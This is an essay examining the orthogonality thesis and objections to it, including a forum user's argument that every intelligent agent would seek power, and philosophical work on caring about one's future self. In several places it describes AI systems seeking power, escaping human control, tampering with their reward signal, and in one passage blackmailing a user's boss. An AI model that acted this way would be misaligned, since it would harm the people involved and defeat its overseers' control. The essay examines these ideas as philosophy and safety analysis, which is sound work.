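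Some goals require an agent to think in a particular way. Arbital gives the example of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips, and accepts that the thesis doesn't cover such cases. A more familiar example is the wish to be spontaneous. A man who wants to give his friend a present on impulse can't do so by calculating which of all possible presents would be the most impulsive. The agent in the proof calculates everything, so it can't achieve this goal.

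Goals about outward actions are less of a problem. Since U assigns numbers to whole histories, it can rank the hiker's climb above a cable car ride. The thesis can therefore include agents that care about what they do as well as agents that care about how things turn out.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally. For example, an agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A reasoner's Gödel statement is roughly a true statement that the reasoner cannot prove, so the content of this goal changes with the agent's intelligence. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that writing them down would take, say, five planets' worth of material, but he allows impossible goals because an agent can still try to achieve them. He argues that highly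 intelligent agents could have more or less any of the remaining goals as a final goal. He doesn't argue separately for less intelligent agents, since one can always make an agent less intelligent.

The first step concerns agents that could exist in theory. Armstrong's draft *General purpose intelligence*, which he posted on a forum in 2012, claimed that the idealised agent AIXI would work with any utility function. A commenter pointed out that AIXI can maximise only functions of its sensory data. The published paper claims instead that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal and let AIXI maximise the signal. This is a weaker result, because an agent that wants a high signal might tamper with the signal instead of pursuing the goal.

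To get from idealised agents to ones that could physically exist, Armstrong imagines a being with a goal G and unlimited resources, which tries to design the best possible real-world AI for pursuing G. If it succeeds, that AI could exist, even though its designer couldn't. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G the designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society with vast resources and a million years to work would fail too. Armstrong finds that claim extraordinary, though the thought experiment doesn't prove that the designer would succeed.

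In the second step he supposes that people can build AIs with roughly human abilities, and asks what goals they could give them. They could at least copy any goal that some human has had, including those of saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". They could then make those goals more extreme, for instance by rewarding the saint for ever more saintly behaviour. The draft of *General purpose intelligence* suggests another method, modelled on a gunman who forces a hostage to obey him. One part of the AI has human-level intelligence and wants only to survive, while a simpler part measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the first part if progress is poor. The whole system then works for G. One could object that the part that does the thinking still pursues G only as a means to survival, so G would be the system's final goal only in a loose sense.

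The last step is about superintelligent AIs that humans might build, directly or through other AIs. In the draft, Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. There might be some goals that no such AI could have, which he calls incompleteness, or all such AIs might end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. He thinks convergence very unlikely because it would have to happen even when the designers saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it. He also considers an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle about each of its options and take the best. Together they would make a superintelligent system that pursues G, so the oracle is possible only if such a system is possible.

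One commenter was not persuaded, suggesting that an AI might be able to improve itself past a certain point only if it has philosophical ability, meaning roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that resist formal treatment. Anyone with enough of this ability, the commenter suggested, might conclude that a particular goal is the right one. Armstrong replied that he was arguing only that this was unlikely, and asked why it should sound more plausible than the same story about mathematical ability. The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do, and that in the minds we know of, skill at answering one seems to go with an inclination to take up the other. Neither had evidence about minds far more capable than ours. Armstrong accordingly writes in the published paper that his results do not prove the thesis for agents we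 could build.

### Possible is not likely

"Orthogonal" can also suggest "uncorrelated", in which case the thesis would mean that we can't infer anything about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. If we also treated its goal as a random draw from all possible goals, we would conclude that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly want something incompatible with human life.

None of the arguments so far supports this. A surgeon could faint at the sight of blood, but it doesn't follow that surgeons faint as often as other people. Similarly, an intelligent agent that wants only paperclips may be possible without being likely. Developers don't choose goals at random, and most of them don't want to build something that would kill them. If the easiest way to build an intelligent machine is to copy features of human minds, many such machines may have recognisably human motives. On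 the other hand, Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count sand than one with human-like values, but that is a claim about likelihood and needs evidence beyond the arguments that such an AI is possible.

The 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* includes a version of the orthogonality thesis that depends on what we know. On this version, as long as we have no idea how superintelligent AIs will come about, we should treat almost any goal as one they might have. Armstrong expected this version to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, because people would know a good deal about the designers, their methods and their typical mistakes. It would still be true that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are logically possible, but that would no longer be the best guide to what the AIs would want.

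### How efficient could such an agent be?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital's page that readers were far too confident in the thesis. He thought the only robust argument for it was about agents with unlimited computing power, and that argument doesn't show how efficient a realistic agent could be. Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap must shrink to nothing as agents become more sophisticated.

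Christiano offered several reasons a gap might persist. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread for their own sake, and it may have to put effort into suppressing them to stay on course. An agent that wanted only to expand could put in less. Useful algorithms may also be good mainly at optimising sensory signals, so that directing them at anything else always uses up part of the agent's resources. And if every part of an agent has to reflect its goal to some extent, a complicated goal will use more resources than a simple one. Christiano expected these inefficiencies to be greater for agents pursuing human values than for agents making paperclips, so he regarded most ways the thesis could fail as bad news.

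Christiano also estimated how much the handicap would matter. If two projects competed to take over the world, and chance typically doubled or halved the productivity of each, a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time. He called a loss of that size regrettable but far from catastrophic. An agent that wastes a twentieth of its effort is still a possible agent, so this kind of handicap counts only against the strong form. But he had doubts about the weak form too. He found even the argument about agents with unlimited computing power a little shaky, and he would not have put the weak form's probability as high as 99%.

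### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the standard case for existential risk, which combines the premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control with the orthogonality thesis. They accept for the sake of argument that each premise is plausible on its own, but argue that the first needs a notion of general intelligence and the second a notion of instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. If so, the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

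The worry is that an AI able to outwit humanity would have to be able to see problems in a wider context, and that such an AI could also question its own goals. An AI that never questions its goals might be too narrow to be dangerous.

One can reply that an agent can examine a goal without giving it up. A woman may think hard about why she loves jazz, conclude that it is an accident of her upbringing, and keep listening to it. An AI could understand how it came to want paperclips and still want them. If skill at prediction and planning across every subject is enough to escape human control, then both premises can use Bostrom's sense of "intelligence". To rebut this reply, one would have to show that reflection this broad always changes an agent's goals, which is a universal claim about reflective agents. Even if the objection succeeds, it refutes an argument that uses the orthogonality thesis,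 not the thesis itself.

### Agents that change their own goals

An agent normally has a reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. But there can be exceptions when other agents are watching. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Alice doesn't trust the promise, because she can foresee that the AI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has treated it well. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that it hates breaking its word, she will trust it, and the AI will do better even by its old goal.

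Similar changes can help in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get its way, unless the other has made the same change. In a stranger case, a paperclip maximiser that expects enemies makes itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make them out of spite, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

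A smarter AI will understand these opportunities better, so its final goal will come to depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues expect this of an AI with rivals strong enough to matter, but an AI far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change its goal. If competition is so fierce that the slightest disadvantage is fatal, they think AIs might give up nearly all their original goals and converge on whatever utility function best helps them survive.

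They present this as a counterexample to strong orthogonality, but they use the term differently from Arbital. Their strong thesis is that more or less any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in every environment, and their weak thesis is that each such pair is compatible in some environment. They acknowledge that their examples don't refute the weak thesis. The examples don't refute Armstrong's version either, because he explicitly sets aside how an agent might change over time and asks only which agents could exist.

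### Separating beliefs from values

The opposite extreme from orthogonality is the idea that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, which some people call the diagonality thesis. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor rejects both this and the strong form of orthogonality. In her view, some features of an agent depend partly, but not entirely, on its intelligence.

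As agents think and learn more, their beliefs tend to settle, although they may still disagree about matters that are very hard to test. A defender of orthogonality could accept this and say that only values can vary freely. But more than one combination of beliefs and values can explain an agent's choices. Suppose one farmer thinks a flood has a probability of 0.1 and cares nine times as much about a sack of grain saved in a flood as about one saved in a dry year. Another thinks the probability is 0.5 and cares about every sack equally. A plan that saves *f* sacks if there is a flood and *d* sacks if there isn't is worth 0.1 × 9*f* + 0.9*d* = 0.9(*f* + *d*) to the first farmer and 0.5(*f* + *d*) to the second, so they rank all such plans in the same order. If they see the same evidence and agree on how strongly it points to a flood, their rankings will continue to match. We therefore can't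 tell from their choices alone whether they differ in their beliefs, in their values, or at all.

This makes it hard to claim that intelligence affects the beliefs of agents in general but not their values. It is less of a problem for the proof by construction, because the agent's builder specifies P and U separately. The weak form requires only that such designs are possible.

### Knowledge and values that develop together

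In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) thinks that separating P and U is itself the mistake, because knowledge and values evolved together in living things. An animal that dislikes a berry's bitter taste is also, in effect, predicting that the berry would be poisonous. Values direct attention to what matters, and without them an agent would have to consider everything. Even in chess, with about 30 moves available per turn and about 60 turns in a game, it would have to examine about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences, and the real world is far less orderly. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

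Heylighen also argues that large language models avoid the problem by learning knowledge and values together from human writing. He says that if we ask one to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, its design won't use human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such models.

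If he is right about language models, they are, like AIXI-tl, one architecture that cannot take every goal. His argument from the frame problem is broader because it applies to any intelligence that keeps its goal apart from its knowledge. It is a serious objection to treating the agent in the proof as a blueprint, since that agent examines every history. But the thesis doesn't require goals and knowledge to be separate, and Armstrong drops that assumption when he discusses AIs that people might build. An agent could have a sense of relevance suited to an odd goal. Programs play ordinary chess well without examining every sequence of moves, and they also play losing chess, in which the aim is to get rid of all one's pieces. A good position in one game may be terrible in the other, so the two programs need different rules of thumb, but both can play well.

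Heylighen himself gives a reason to doubt that values learned from human writing will always exclude harmful plans. Earlier in the same paper, he imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by blackmailing the user's boss with incriminating facts it has found. He says developers can prevent this with guardrails, but they would hardly need guardrails if the AI could never think of such a plan.

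## The argument that any intelligent agent would prepare for unknown goals

The post that prompted the forum exchange was *Orthogonality Thesis is wrong*, by a member who labels himself DL in a later transcript. DL argues that every intelligent agent will end up seeking power, even if it starts out wanting nothing. He says his proof makes no assumptions and uses only self-evident first principles. The post drew many downvotes and a long discussion, mostly about whether the proof assumes that agents care about their own future goals.

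### The argument step by step

DL starts with an agent that isn't aware of having a goal. From the agent's point of view, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I do not know my goal.
2. I may have one all the same, or acquire one later.
3. I can't rule this out, because I would have to know everything, including the future.
4. So I ought to prepare for any goal.
5. Preparing for any goal means seeking power, because power helps with whatever the goal turns out to be.

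DL thinks agents that already have a goal will reach the same conclusion, because they can't be certain that the goal will last.

DL defends the argument with analogies. A person who knows of no threats isn't necessarily safe, and people go for health checks because they could be ill without knowing it. In the same way, he says, an agent that knows of no goal can't conclude that it has none. This is a fair point about ignorance, but someone who goes for a health check already wants to be healthy, and DL's agent doesn't yet want anything.

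Concluding "I ought to prepare" therefore raises Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is". One critic thought that even "I may have a goal" affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent starts with a rule to take that possibility seriously and act on it, which is already something like a goal. Another asked why the agent should care about preparing. Any answer invites another "why?", until we reach something we have assumed the agent cares about. DL agreed that his argument contains an "ought" but said that he had derived it from the agent's uncertainty, not assumed it.

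Even if he is right about that, it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent will do what it ought to. The first critic believes that children ought not to be tortured, but he doesn't infer that every intelligent machine would try to prevent it. DL also needs the premise that intelligent agents always act on reasons of this kind.

It is also unclear what sort of unknown goal the agent is preparing for. The agent might already have the goal without realising it, as people sometimes do, or might acquire it later. DL also has in mind a "rational goal" that logic alone could reveal. To show that such a goal might exist, he cited Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Fitch's paradox of knowability, an argument that if every truth could be known, every truth would already be known. He inferred that "a rational goal exists" might be an unknowable truth. The critic replied that the fact that some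 truths are unknowable doesn't show that any particular statement might be one of them, and that "rational goal" may be too vague for the statement to be true or false.

### "Why assume the agent cares about its future-states at all?"

The same critic asked this question, and also asked why the agent should want its hypothetical goals fulfilled rather than frustrated, or have any preference at all. He then asked DL to explain what he meant by "agent", "care" and "future states" without using those words. DL referred him to the LessWrong wiki for the first two, and defined future states as the "numeric value of agent's utility function in the future".

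DL uses an unusual definition of a future state: the score that the agent's later utility function will give. Normally, a forest still standing in a hundred years would count as a future state. A woman who wants the forest to stand cares about the future in the ordinary sense, but if she expects to become greedy and want to sell the timber, she may hope that her later wish goes unfulfilled. DL's argument therefore requires the agent to want its later goals satisfied, whatever they are, and not just to care about how the world turns out.

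This premise doesn't follow from the wiki's definition of an agent. The definition requires a utility function, but an agent's current utility function need not give any weight to the one it will have next year. The critic rejected the definition anyway, because he considers humans to be agents even though they don't quite have utility functions. He was more interested in what programs with "extreme and broad mental capabilities" would do, and he doubted that all of them would need a utility function, even an implicit one.

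DL then contrasted the claim that an agent does nothing unless it has a goal with the claim that it does nothing if it is certain it will never have one. He thought his opponents were assuming the first without proof. The critic answered that someone reasoning about all possible agents cannot assume either claim. The critic added that DL's conclusion might be correct for the narrower class of agents that meet his assumptions, but that it was irrelevant to the orthogonality thesis. DL disagreed and repeated that all intelligent agents would converge on preparing for any goal.

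DL chose an agent without a goal because he thought a single proof would be enough to refute the thesis. But a commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* correctly pointed out that the thesis isn't about intelligences that have no goals. If an agent without a goal began seeking power, that wouldn't show that an intelligent agent can't want paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with every intelligent agent seeking power as a means to its own goal. Bostrom defends the thesis in the same paper as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue similar means. DL would threaten the thesis only if he could establish his more radical claim, that an agent that understood the argument would dismiss all its other goals.

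### Who has to prove what

DL called the question about future states a "burden of proof fallacy". He said that even if his proof failed to convince the critic, that didn't make the critic right, and that he could just as well ask for proof that agents *don't* care about their future states.

He is right that a failed proof doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, but the critic wasn't claiming that agents don't care about their future states. DL had made a claim about every intelligent agent, and a critic can point out that the proof misses some cases without proving anything about those cases. If a man says that every swan in the country is white because he has checked all the lakes, someone can reasonably ask about the rivers without claiming to have seen a black swan there.

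The critic would need his own argument if he went further and said that some intelligent agent really is indifferent to its later goals. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis need one too, because the thesis is also a positive claim. The short post *orthogonality thesis seems wrong* makes a related case, objecting that the thesis assumes there are no objective values merely because nobody has discovered any. Commenters replied that the thesis doesn't depend on this assumption, because an intelligent agent could ignore objective values even if they exist.

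That reply is itself a claim about which agents are possible, so it needs support, for instance from the proof by construction. Armstrong wrote that his 2012 draft would succeed if it forced his opponents, too, to give positive arguments for their position instead of assuming it as the default.

### Two outcomes and an unknown goal

A small example shows which agents DL's argument covers. Suppose an agent faces two possible outcomes, A and B. Tomorrow it will acquire a goal that is equally likely to favour either one, and it will then act on that goal if it still can. Today it can commit irreversibly to A or to B, or keep both options open without losing anything.

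For an agent that wants its later goal met, success is worth 1 and failure 0. Keeping both options open is worth 1, because the agent will succeed whichever goal it acquires. Committing to A or to B is worth 1/2, because the agent will succeed only if the goal turns out to favour the option it chose. Other agents value these three choices differently.

| What the agent wants today | Keep both open | Commit to A | Commit to B | Best choice |
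|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its later goal met, whatever it is | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Keep both open |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | No reason to prefer any |
| Its later goal frustrated | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Commit to either |
| Outcome A, whatever it wants tomorrow | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | Commit to A |

All four agents have the same information and do the same arithmetic correctly. They choose differently because they want different things today, so better prediction wouldn't change any of their choices. The last agent is like a man who has decided to quit smoking and throws away his cigarettes because he expects to want one tomorrow.

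DL's argument works for the first agent. A secretary who will learn tomorrow whether her boss is flying to Paris or Rome should hold a seat on each flight if there is no charge, because she already wants to carry out tomorrow's instruction, whatever it turns out to be. A student who doesn't know which career she will want, but hopes her older self will be content, has a similar reason to choose a broad course of study.

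Preparing usually means giving something up, however, and the agent may never acquire a goal. Let *r* be the probability that it does, and *c* the loss from keeping both options open. Keeping them open is worth *r* − *c* and committing to one is worth *r*/2, so the agent should keep them open only if *c* is less than *r*/2. That limit is 1/2 if the agent is certain to acquire a goal, and 0.005 if the probability is 1%.

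So an agent still has a reason to keep its options open if it wants its later goal met and expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. DL may be right that no agent can be certain it will never have a goal, but this shows only that *r* is above zero. If *r* is tiny, it justifies very little effort unless the stakes are enormous.

### Infinite stakes

DL argues that they could be. He uses Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger offers no evidence but promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minute probability of it seems to outweigh everything else. In his version, the outcome has infinite utility, so any action that might lead to it dominates the agent's decisions, however improbable the outcome is. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis is right only if an agent is certain that no such outcome exists, and that no agent can be certain of this.

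The critic replied that he would be more inclined to agree if he made four assumptions:

- All agents have utility functions, or behave exactly as if they did.
- They maximise these functions in a straightforward way, for instance without discounting infinities.
- The functions are about states of the universe.
- Infinite expected utilities typically favour one action over another.

The last of these is doubtful even for a utility maximiser. If preparing has one chance in a thousand of leading to an infinitely good outcome and dancing a jig has one chance in a trillion, both have infinite expected utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer preparing. If an action could also lead to an infinitely bad outcome, its expected utility is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The critic couldn't completely rule out that moving his thumb slightly upwards would doom him to an eternity in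 hell, but he didn't think the possibility was worth worrying about.

DL could add a rule that an agent should always choose the action with the best chance of an infinitely good outcome. But this rule would be another assumption, and it would favour power only if power improved that chance.

It also matters whose utility is infinite. An outcome has a utility only if some utility function assigns it one. An agent that wants nothing assigns every outcome a utility of zero, and an agent whose utilities never exceed 100 assigns no outcome an infinite utility. DL could reply that either agent might acquire a different utility function later, but that would still leave open why the agent should care today about the utilities that function would assign.

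The critic thought that he understood the reasoning behind Pascal's mugging and was not moved by it. DL attributed this to his lacking an "unavoidable urge to be rational", which he expected advanced AI to have. The critic agreed that the superhuman AIs people are likely to build would mostly be more consistent than he is, but he didn't think consistency would make them give in to the mugger. For example, an agent could maximise its median reward instead of its expected reward. Given a choice between a 1% chance of a million dollars and a certain dollar, it would take the dollar, because the gamble's median result is nothing. The critic doubted that anyone would build such an agent, but he saw nothing logically inconsistent in it.

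### From open options to power

In the example with two outcomes, the agent only has to wait to keep both open. DL's conclusion, however, is about seeking power. He thinks it is easy to get from keeping options open to seeking power because more power means, by definition, more options.

Preparing for an unknown goal can defeat that goal. Commenters gave the examples "do minimal work" and "use minimum resources", and asked what would happen if the unknown goal was "do not prepare". If an agent spends a year gathering resources and then discovers that its goal was to gather none, it can't undo what it did. DL answered that an agent with such a goal would drop it once it understood that power was the only rational goal, but this answer relies on the conclusion he was trying to prove.

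Another problem is that different preparations keep different options open. If one plan would let an agent reach A or B later, and another would let it reach C or D, which plan gives it more useful power depends on which outcomes it is likely to want. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses a formal theory of decisions to examine instrumental convergence, and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. But he warns that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. This problem would be most severe for an agent preparing for any goal at all.

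Even when more power is useful, gathering it forever may not be. DL had claimed elsewhere that an intelligent paperclip maximiser would put all its effort into protecting itself, because there would always be more threats to deal with, and would probably never get around to making paperclips. A commenter who goes by Gerardus Mercator tested this with a specific goal, under which the value of a strategy *S* is the expected number of paperclips in existence, added up over all future time:

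u(*S*) = ∫₀^∞ E[paperclips existing at time *t* | *S*] d*t*

If the agent only protects itself, it makes no paperclips and scores 0. If it first tries to make one paperclip and then only protects itself, its expected score is *p* × *x*, where *p* is its chance of making the paperclip and *x* is the paperclip's expected life in years. With a 90% chance and an expected life of 100 years, that is 90 paperclip-years. Making the paperclip probably shortens the agent's expected survival, but the score doesn't count survival, which matters only as a means to paperclips.

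This refutes the claim that a paperclip maximiser would prepare forever, but not the claim that it would prepare for a very long time. Mercator expected it to seek power, perhaps as much as it could, until it felt safe enough to work on its goal. DL said he thought he agreed, and that he would leave the paperclip maximiser out of later posts because it had not been the critical part of his argument.

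### Today's goal or tomorrow's

In later threads, DL gave a more direct defense of the assumption about caring. He said that intelligence is the ability to pick actions that lead to better outcomes, and that we should judge an outcome by the utility function the agent will have when the outcome arrives. In his view, an agent that ignores its later goals chooses worse outcomes and is therefore less intelligent.

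*Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes a superintelligent agent that wants to make cups but knows that its final goal will change to making paperclips on New Year's Eve. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. In another version, the factory needs six hours to begin production, so an agent that cared about its later goal would start it by six in the evening. DL asked three chatbots when the agent would start the factory. Two chose six o'clock and one chose midnight.

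A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* thought the cup-maker would have no preference about when to start the factory. If it is programmed to choose whatever leads to the most cups and to break ties at random, it will start at a random time, because every starting time leads to the same number of cups even though someone will replace the program at midnight. He thought DL was imagining a different agent, one that tries to maximise a variable called "utility" whatever that variable measures.

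DL's example is well chosen because the agent could start the factory early without making any fewer cups, so even a very slight concern for its later goal would be reason enough to do so. Without that concern, the cup-maker has no more reason to start the factory early than late, so in this choice it is like the agent in the table that wants nothing.

The two views lead to different actions when the goals conflict. DL described a paperclip maximiser that will turn into a paperclip minimiser in a year and must now make a decision that takes two years to carry out. Mercator expected it to follow its current goal, and to destroy itself just before the year was up to stop its later self from getting rid of paperclips. DL thought it should follow the later goal, because that is the goal it will have when the outcome arrives. In *Alignment is not intelligent*, DL discussed a paperclip maximiser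 whose goal will change in a week to the pursuit of happiness, and thought it should work on both goals if they don't conflict.

The commenter on the cup example offered a human version. Suppose a kind man knows he has a 1% chance of becoming a violent psychopath who will enjoy torturing people. He wouldn't note down his friends' addresses and weaknesses in case they became useful. He would be more likely to warn them about himself. DL replied that it would be reasonable for the man to try to stop himself but also to order torture equipment in case he failed. That is consistent with DL's principle, but few people would think the kind man unintelligent for not ordering the equipment.

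Other examples seem to favour DL because the person's deeper goal stays the same. Someone who hates chocolate but knows she will love it tomorrow might sensibly buy some today, because she wants to enjoy herself on both days. A traveller might accept free checked baggage without knowing what she will put in it. DL also mentioned a newly built paperclip maximiser that doesn't yet know what a paperclip is and might recklessly destroy a paperclip factory. Mercator agreed that it should be cautious, since it has a lot to learn about how to achieve its goal, but he didn't think this gave it a reason to serve a different goal later.

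DL appealed to robust decision-making, a method that favours plans with good results across many possible futures. The method is sound when we are unsure what will happen, but it requires us to decide what counts as a good result in each future. Robust plans will tend to keep the agent's options open if we score each future by the goal the agent will have by then, but they will be plans for making cups if we score every future by the number of cups.

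DL's best reply is probably that an agent unmoved by its later goals is missing something. He makes this point about planning horizons in *Alignment is not intelligent*, much of which is a conversation with the chatbot Claude. When Claude suggests an intelligence that considers only immediate consequences, DL answers that this would be a limited intelligence. That's plausible if the agent can't foresee later events, but the cup-maker can foresee everything, including the exact minute it will start wanting paperclips, and still not care. DL could define "intelligent" so that an agent must also care about its later goals. His conclusion would then apply to a larger share of the agents he calls intelligent, but the definition would exclude the cup-maker, even though it would be just as good at making cups.

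## Whether an agent must care about its own future

DL's cup-maker knows exactly what it will want after midnight and doesn't care about it. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a person who treated her own future that way would be making a mistake. They mostly discuss a person's future feelings, such as the pain of next month's dental work, which are only some of the future states an agent can care about. A person can also care about a future that isn't her own, as when a woman wants a forest to stand for centuries after her death.

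### Sidgwick's question

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised the problem in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), while comparing egoism, which says each person should seek her own greatest happiness, with utilitarianism, which says she should seek everyone's. An egoist can ask a utilitarian why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's. Sidgwick saw that the egoist faces a similar question: "Why should I sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future?" An egoist who saves for his old age goes without things now so that an old man can have them later. If he won't do the same for a stranger, he needs to explain why the old man is different.

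The egoist's natural answer is that the old man will be him. Sidgwick thought this was hardest to defend for followers of Hume, who held that a self is only a series of connected experiences. On that view, the egoist's present feelings belong to the same series as the old man's, while the stranger's belong to another. It isn't obvious why this should give the egoist more reason to care about the old man's feelings than about the stranger's.

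Sidgwick took it to be self-evident that we have no reason to care less about a pleasure merely because it comes later, although we may care less about it if it is uncertain. But he pointed out that someone can doubt this just as an egoist doubts the utilitarian's principle. People tend to overlook this doubt because they rarely ask for a reason to look after themselves.

### Nagel's timeless reasons

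In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tries to supply the missing reason. If you will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks, you seem to have a reason to take lessons now. On the view Nagel rejects, you have that reason only if the lessons serve something you want now, such as a successful trip. That view implies that someone who knew she would need Italian but had no such desire would make no mistake by doing nothing.

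Nagel argues that reasons are timeless, meaning that if there is a reason for something to happen at a certain time, there is also a reason to help bring it about at any earlier time when you can. Your position in time affects what you can do about the reason, but not whether it counts.

Nagel argues that the present is only one of the times in a person's life, and the others are equally real. Someone who accepts that she will have a reason next month, but thinks it has no bearing on what to do today, is dissociated from her own future. Nagel then makes a parallel argument that other people are as real as we are, so their reasons also count. He therefore accepts Sidgwick's comparison and concludes that we have reason to care about both our own future and other people.

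The argument from unknown goals needs this kind of principle, because it would take an agent from "I will have a reason tomorrow" to "I have a reason to prepare today" without relying on any present desire. But having a goal tomorrow may not be the same as having a reason tomorrow. Nagel himself discusses a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status when he is older. If merely wanting something gives a person a reason to get it, the young man should start preparing for the comfortable life he now despises. If the thing also has to be worth wanting, he may refuse, just as a kind man who expects to become cruel may refuse to prepare for it.

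Desires that a person has lost raise another difficulty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit recalls that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Few people would think he had a reason to write poems decades later for the sake of his younger self. Yet if desires give reasons and all reasons are timeless, it is hard to see why a future desire gives him a reason now but his old desire doesn't.

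Even if Nagel is right about reasons, some agents may ignore them. He describes the dissociated person as making a mistake, which implies that such a person is at least possible.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. On any other day, he would rather be in agony next Tuesday than have a slight pain next Wednesday. No false belief explains this preference, since he knows that he will be the one who suffers, that the pain will be just as bad, and that the names of the days are only a convention.

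Parfit thinks this man is irrational, because the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. He says much the same about someone who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. In both cases, the person's concern changes at an arbitrary point in time.

This verdict doesn't imply that everyone must care equally about her whole future. Parfit attacks that view in the same book, using Sidgwick's question. If a theory allows me to favour myself over other people, he argues, it is hard to explain why it forbids me to favour the present over the future. An agent that cared about none of its future pains would treat Tuesdays and Wednesdays alike, so any charge of arbitrariness would need a different basis. Parfit does condemn such an agent in *On What Matters* (2011), but on the separate ground that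 everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever she desires now.

Sharon Street defends the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks we are too quick to call him irrational because the example is only a sketch, and that we should imagine in detail what it would be like to have this attitude coherently. Suppose he can have an operation on Tuesday with 8 units of pain or on Wednesday with 1 unit. On Sunday, he pays a fee to get the Tuesday appointment. On Tuesday morning he minds the pain, so he pays another fee to move the operation to Wednesday, which he could have chosen for free at the start.

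A more careful man with the same indifference would foresee this. On Sunday he would either arrange things so that he couldn't cancel, or save his money and accept Wednesday. He would still be very strange, but he would no longer waste money, and each decision would make sense given what he cared about at the time. In Street's view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values she starts with and what follows from them, so if the man's values really are coherent, he isn't wrong by any independent standard.

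Paying two fees for nothing can still seem irrational, even if each payment made sense at the time. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, offers an explanation without any special rule for choices over time. People have a standing desire to tell flattering but plausible stories about their own lives. A wasteful series of choices makes a poor story, so at least one of the choices served that desire badly. Doody presents the desire as a psychological fact about creatures like us, so the explanation wouldn't apply to an agent with no interest in its own life story.

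Bostrom needs only the claim that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent", since he could still plan well. Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an agent that lacks some faculty needed to understand them could still be a superb planner and have a great influence on the world.

Some people who share Parfit's verdict reply that a mind able to work out calculus and physics for itself would also work out that it doesn't matter whether pain falls on a Tuesday. But an engineer's mistake in physics may make her bridge fall down, whereas the man's indifference doesn't lead him to any false prediction. He already knows that the day of the week makes no difference to how the pain feels. If he is still missing something, it is a truth about what is worth caring about. The objector would have to show that being good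 at prediction and planning is enough to discover that truth, and that the man would change his preferences once he discovered it.

Parfit and Street disagree about how to judge the man, but Parfit's verdict doesn't imply that he is impossible. If he is possible, the claim that every possible agent cares about all of its future pains is false, whether Parfit or Street is right about him.

### Aims that belong to agency

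Constitutivists think that certain aims or standards are part of being an agent, much as an interest in checkmate is part of playing chess. If they are right, we could learn something about every agent without examining what each one wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions a modest version, on which a tendency to take suitable means to one's ends is part of what it is to intend, desire or act.

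Christine Korsgaard defends a more ambitious version in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She argues that an action must come from the agent as a whole. If a woman sets out for the library but turns whichever way her strongest impulse pushes her at each moment, she isn't directing her own movements. To act, she has to unify herself by following principles she is prepared to stand by on other occasions. Korsgaard thinks this ultimately commits the woman to Kant's moral law.

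Her earlier paper *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a response to Parfit, bears more directly on Sidgwick's question. Almost any action takes time, and many are part of much longer plans. A woman who puts bread in the oven relies on herself to take it out. Korsgaard concludes that we have to identify with our future selves to be the agents we are now.

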